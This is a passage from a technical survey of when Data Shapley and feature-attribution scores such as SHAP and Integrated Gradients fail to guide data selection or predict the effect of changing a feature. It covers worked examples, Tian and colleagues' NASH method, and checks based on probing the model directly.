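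over all sets S that contain neither, multiplied by positive weights. By assumption, no term is negative, so every clean example ranks above every bad one, apart from possible ties. The clean examples are also the best training set of their size, since one can turn any other set of that size into it by swapping bad examples for clean ones.

Researchers who flip labels at random create almost exactly this situation. Finding those labels then reveals little about the order of the clean examples, which the theorem leaves open. For example, suppose a fourth owner has wrong labels that lower performance by 0.1 whenever they are included. That owner's value is −0.1, and the others keep their values of 1/3. Data Shapley finds the bad data perfectly in all three cases, but its values still don't show whether {1, 2} is better than {1, 3}.

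Experiments by Wang and colleagues fit this account. They trained logistic regression on the examples with the highest values and compared the result with 50,000 random selections of each size. On the original datasets, Data Shapley did slightly better or worse than the average random selection and far worse than the best one. When they had flipped many labels, it came close to the best random selection or beat it. They measured performance on the same validation set they had used to compute the values, which should have helped Data Shapley and makes its poor results on the original data more convincing.

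This also affects how to interpret Data Shapley's good all-round results in OpenDataVal, because the tests that removed and added training examples used data with a fifth of the labels wrong. The *dattri* benchmark leaves out data selection, citing Wang and colleagues' criticism, and keeps mislabel detection as its only practical task. That avoids a problematic test, but the benchmark then cannot show whether a method helps to choose among clean examples.

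Real labelling mistakes may not meet the theorem's condition. In Tang and colleagues' X-ray study, some of the highest-valued images had wrong labels and some of the lowest-valued had correct ones. Unless errors in estimating the values explain this, replacing a mislabelled image with a correctly labelled one must sometimes have lowered the measured accuracy.

Even with perfect labels, redundancy can make the top of a ranking a poor training set. Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, analysed data made up of r equal groups of m interchangeable examples, where a single example teaches the model everything its group can. If covering a group is worth ρ, each example has a Data Shapley value of ρ/m, so picking the highest values amounts to picking at random. In a large dataset, k picks then cover on average

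r × (1 − (1 − 1/r)ᵏ)

groups. Ten picks from ten groups cover about 6.5, whereas recalculating each example's contribution after every pick would cover all ten.

Real scores can do worse than this. Bai and Zhi scored CIFAR-10 photos with KNN-Shapley, using image features from a pretrained network. The ten highest-valued photos covered 5.3 of the ten classes on average and gave 43 per cent accuracy, compared with 6.3 classes and 54 per cent for ten random photos. Taking the highest-valued photo from each class raised accuracy to 68 per cent. Both selections used the same scores, so the lower accuracy came from how the photos were selected. Balancing classes works only if the classes match the groups the model needs to learn. The formula also assumes groups of equal size. If they are unequal, a ranking that happens to favour small groups can cover more groups than random selection.

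### Separate values for each validation example

In *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) reply that the performance function in machine learning "is not arbitrary", because it comes from a real model and dataset. They agree that ranking by Data Shapley can fail, but argue that the values become informative when computed separately for each validation example.

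Tian and colleagues assume that each training email is either consistently helpful or consistently harmful for a given validation email. Adding a helpful one may correct a wrong prediction but never makes a correct prediction wrong, and the reverse holds for a harmful one. Under this assumption, they prove that training sets that lead to a correct prediction have a higher sum of values on average than those that lead to a wrong one.

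In a check with logistic regression on one dataset, no training example violated the assumption in more than 0.16 per cent of the sampled additions. This is weaker support than it seems, because adding one example to a training set rarely changes a particular prediction.

Averaging the separate values over the validation set would achieve nothing, because Shapley values are additive and the average is just the ordinary Data Shapley value. Tian and colleagues' method, NASH, instead adds up the values of the selected training examples for each validation example, applies a curve that flattens out, and then sums over the validation set. It chooses the training set M to maximise

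the sum over validation examples t of [1 − e^(−λ × the sum of φᵢ(t) over i in M)]

where φᵢ(t) is the value of training example i for validation example t, and λ sets how quickly the curve flattens. (The constant 1 makes no difference to the choice.) Further support for a validation example that already has plenty counts for little, so the method looks for training data that helps elsewhere. It builds the set by repeatedly adding the example that raises this total most.

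The duplicate case shows how this helps. The three owners have values of 1/2, 1/2 and 0 on parts A and B of the validation set, and 0, 0 and 1 on part C. Across the three parts, the pair {1, 2} has sums of 1, 1 and 0, while {1, 3} has 1/2, 1/2 and 1. Both pairs total 2, so ordinary Data Shapley cannot distinguish them. With λ = 2, the curve gives totals of 1.73 and 2.13, which correctly ranks {1, 3} higher. In the separate case, both pairs get 1.73, which is also correct.

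The complementary case satisfies the same assumption and has exactly the same separate values as the duplicate case, so NASH would choose {1, 3} there too, although {1, 2} performs twice as well. Separate values retain more information than a single average, but they don't distinguish data that repeats other data from data that completes it. Using the flattening curve means assuming that repetition is more common.

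In Tian and colleagues' experiments, NASH selected better training data than random choice and ordinary Data Shapley at every size they tested. The tasks included logistic regression on tabular data and fine-tuning language models up to Llama-2-7B, with and without added label errors. The main results are for validation accuracy, which NASH is designed to raise. NASH needs almost no extra computation, because the training runs used for ordinary Data Shapley already show which validation examples each model gets right.

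### Feature scores and nearby predictions

Wang and colleagues took their approach from *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), which examines whether feature scores show how a prediction would change if one feature changed. For example, a rejected loan applicant might want to know whether a higher income would help, or a doctor whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis.

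The theorem covers feature attribution methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if the scores for an input add up to the model's output on that input minus its average output on a chosen baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone.

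For example, suppose a model's only feature is income, and its output is 0.4 at the baseline income of zero and 0.6 for an applicant who earns $50,000. Completeness requires income's score to be 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The output might rise steadily with income, or it might rise to 0.8 at $25,000 and then fall steadily, passing through 0.6 at $50,000. Income scores 0.2 in both cases, but earning slightly more than $50,000 raises the output in the first case and lowers it in the second.

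Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs exist for any two ways a model might respond to one feature near the input, under two assumptions. First, the feature can vary around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the range of interest. Second, the possible models include ones that behave in either way within that range and consist of straight-line pieces elsewhere, as neural networks of reasonable size can. A rule based only on the feature's score then has two guaranteed success rates that add up to at most 1, as in Wang and colleagues' theorem. Linear models are too simple to meet the second assumption, and their scores do show how the prediction responds.

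This result does not apply to plain gradients for small enough changes, because they measure the slope at the input itself. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proves that a gradient is uninformative about predictions elsewhere if the model could be any differentiable function, but informative if the model's slope and curvature are limited. In the loan example, the first model's output rises by 0.004 per $1,000. If that slope can change by at most 0.0001 with each further $1,000, the output must keep rising for at least another $40,000. Similarly, SHAP is uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, but informative if the tree must be shallow.

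Correlated features are another obstacle. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents an impossibility result for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups instead of single features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns rankings that must hold across equally good models. If two features contain nearly the same information, one model may rely on the first and another on the second, so no single ranking of the two can be faithful to both models. The paper proposes averaging scores over many models, but the averaged scores no longer rank features within a correlated group.

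### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then running the model on inputs altered to suit that task. For the loan applicant, this means entering higher incomes and checking the model's outputs.

They also show how many runs can be enough to find out whether a model reacts to a feature. Suppose the output can change by at most L per unit of the feature, and that somewhere well inside a range of length δ it differs from its normal value by ε. It must then also differ for a distance of about ε/L on each side, which is a share q = 2ε/(Lδ) of the range. If we test n random points, the chance of missing the reaction completely is at most

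(1 − q)ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, q is 0.4, so five random tests miss the reaction less than 8 per cent of the time. The number of tests needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can vary together. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that it takes roughly 20,000 runs to detect a reaction about 90 per cent of the time. This is practical for a small classifier but requires a lot of compute for a large model. The guarantee also requires a known limit L on how fast the output can change.

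### From the worst case to ordinary practice

In these theorems, a rule is "no better than guessing" if its guaranteed success rate, meaning the lowest across every model or performance function that the assumptions allow, is no higher than that of guessing. A rule could be right for 99 per cent of the models that engineers train and still meet this definition because it fails on some other permitted model. The theorems therefore don't show how often a rule fails in ordinary use.

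Researchers often recommend SHAP, Integrated Gradients and Data Shapley because these methods satisfy desirable mathematical properties. The proofs show that those properties alone do not make the scores reliable for choosing data or predicting the effect of a change.

The theorems also assume that the user sees only the scores, which is often untrue. Calculating exact Data Shapley values for the three owners requires training one model on {1, 2} and another on {1, 3}, so anyone who has done it can compare the two models directly. For large datasets, people train on only a sample of the possible subsets, and KNN-Shapley requires no training on subsets.

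How often scores are misleading depends on the models and the settings. Bilodeau and colleagues consider a family of simple models that includes f(x) = ax² − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, and ask whether the score at x = 1 has the same sign as the slope. The signs disagree for about 30 per cent of the models if the baseline is symmetric around zero and x² averages 0.6 over it, but for only about 2 per cent if the baseline is the single point x = 0.77, where x² is also about 0.6.

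Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that the training data or algorithm might make scores for trained networks more reliable than the theory guarantees, so they tested this on five tabular and three image datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and checked if the scores predicted the direction of the effect and whether it was large. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method did well on images. The image tests were especially hard because each feature was a single pixel, which usually has little effect on the output.

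Wang and colleagues offer a way to check in advance whether Data Shapley suits a selection task. They prove that it picks the best training set of every size if performance has the form

v(S) = f(w₀ + the sum of wᵢ over i in S)

where f is an increasing function and each example has a fixed weight wᵢ. The duplicate case cannot have this form. Owners 1 and 2 are each better alone than owner 3, so they would need the largest weights, yet together they are the worst pair.

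To apply the check, an engineer fits a function of this form to the subset performances already measured while estimating the values. Wang and colleagues did this for 200 versions of each dataset, varying the share of flipped labels. Data Shapley selected better training data when the fit was better, and its results varied widely when the fit was poor. Wang and colleagues are less confident about using the fit to compare datasets from different fields.
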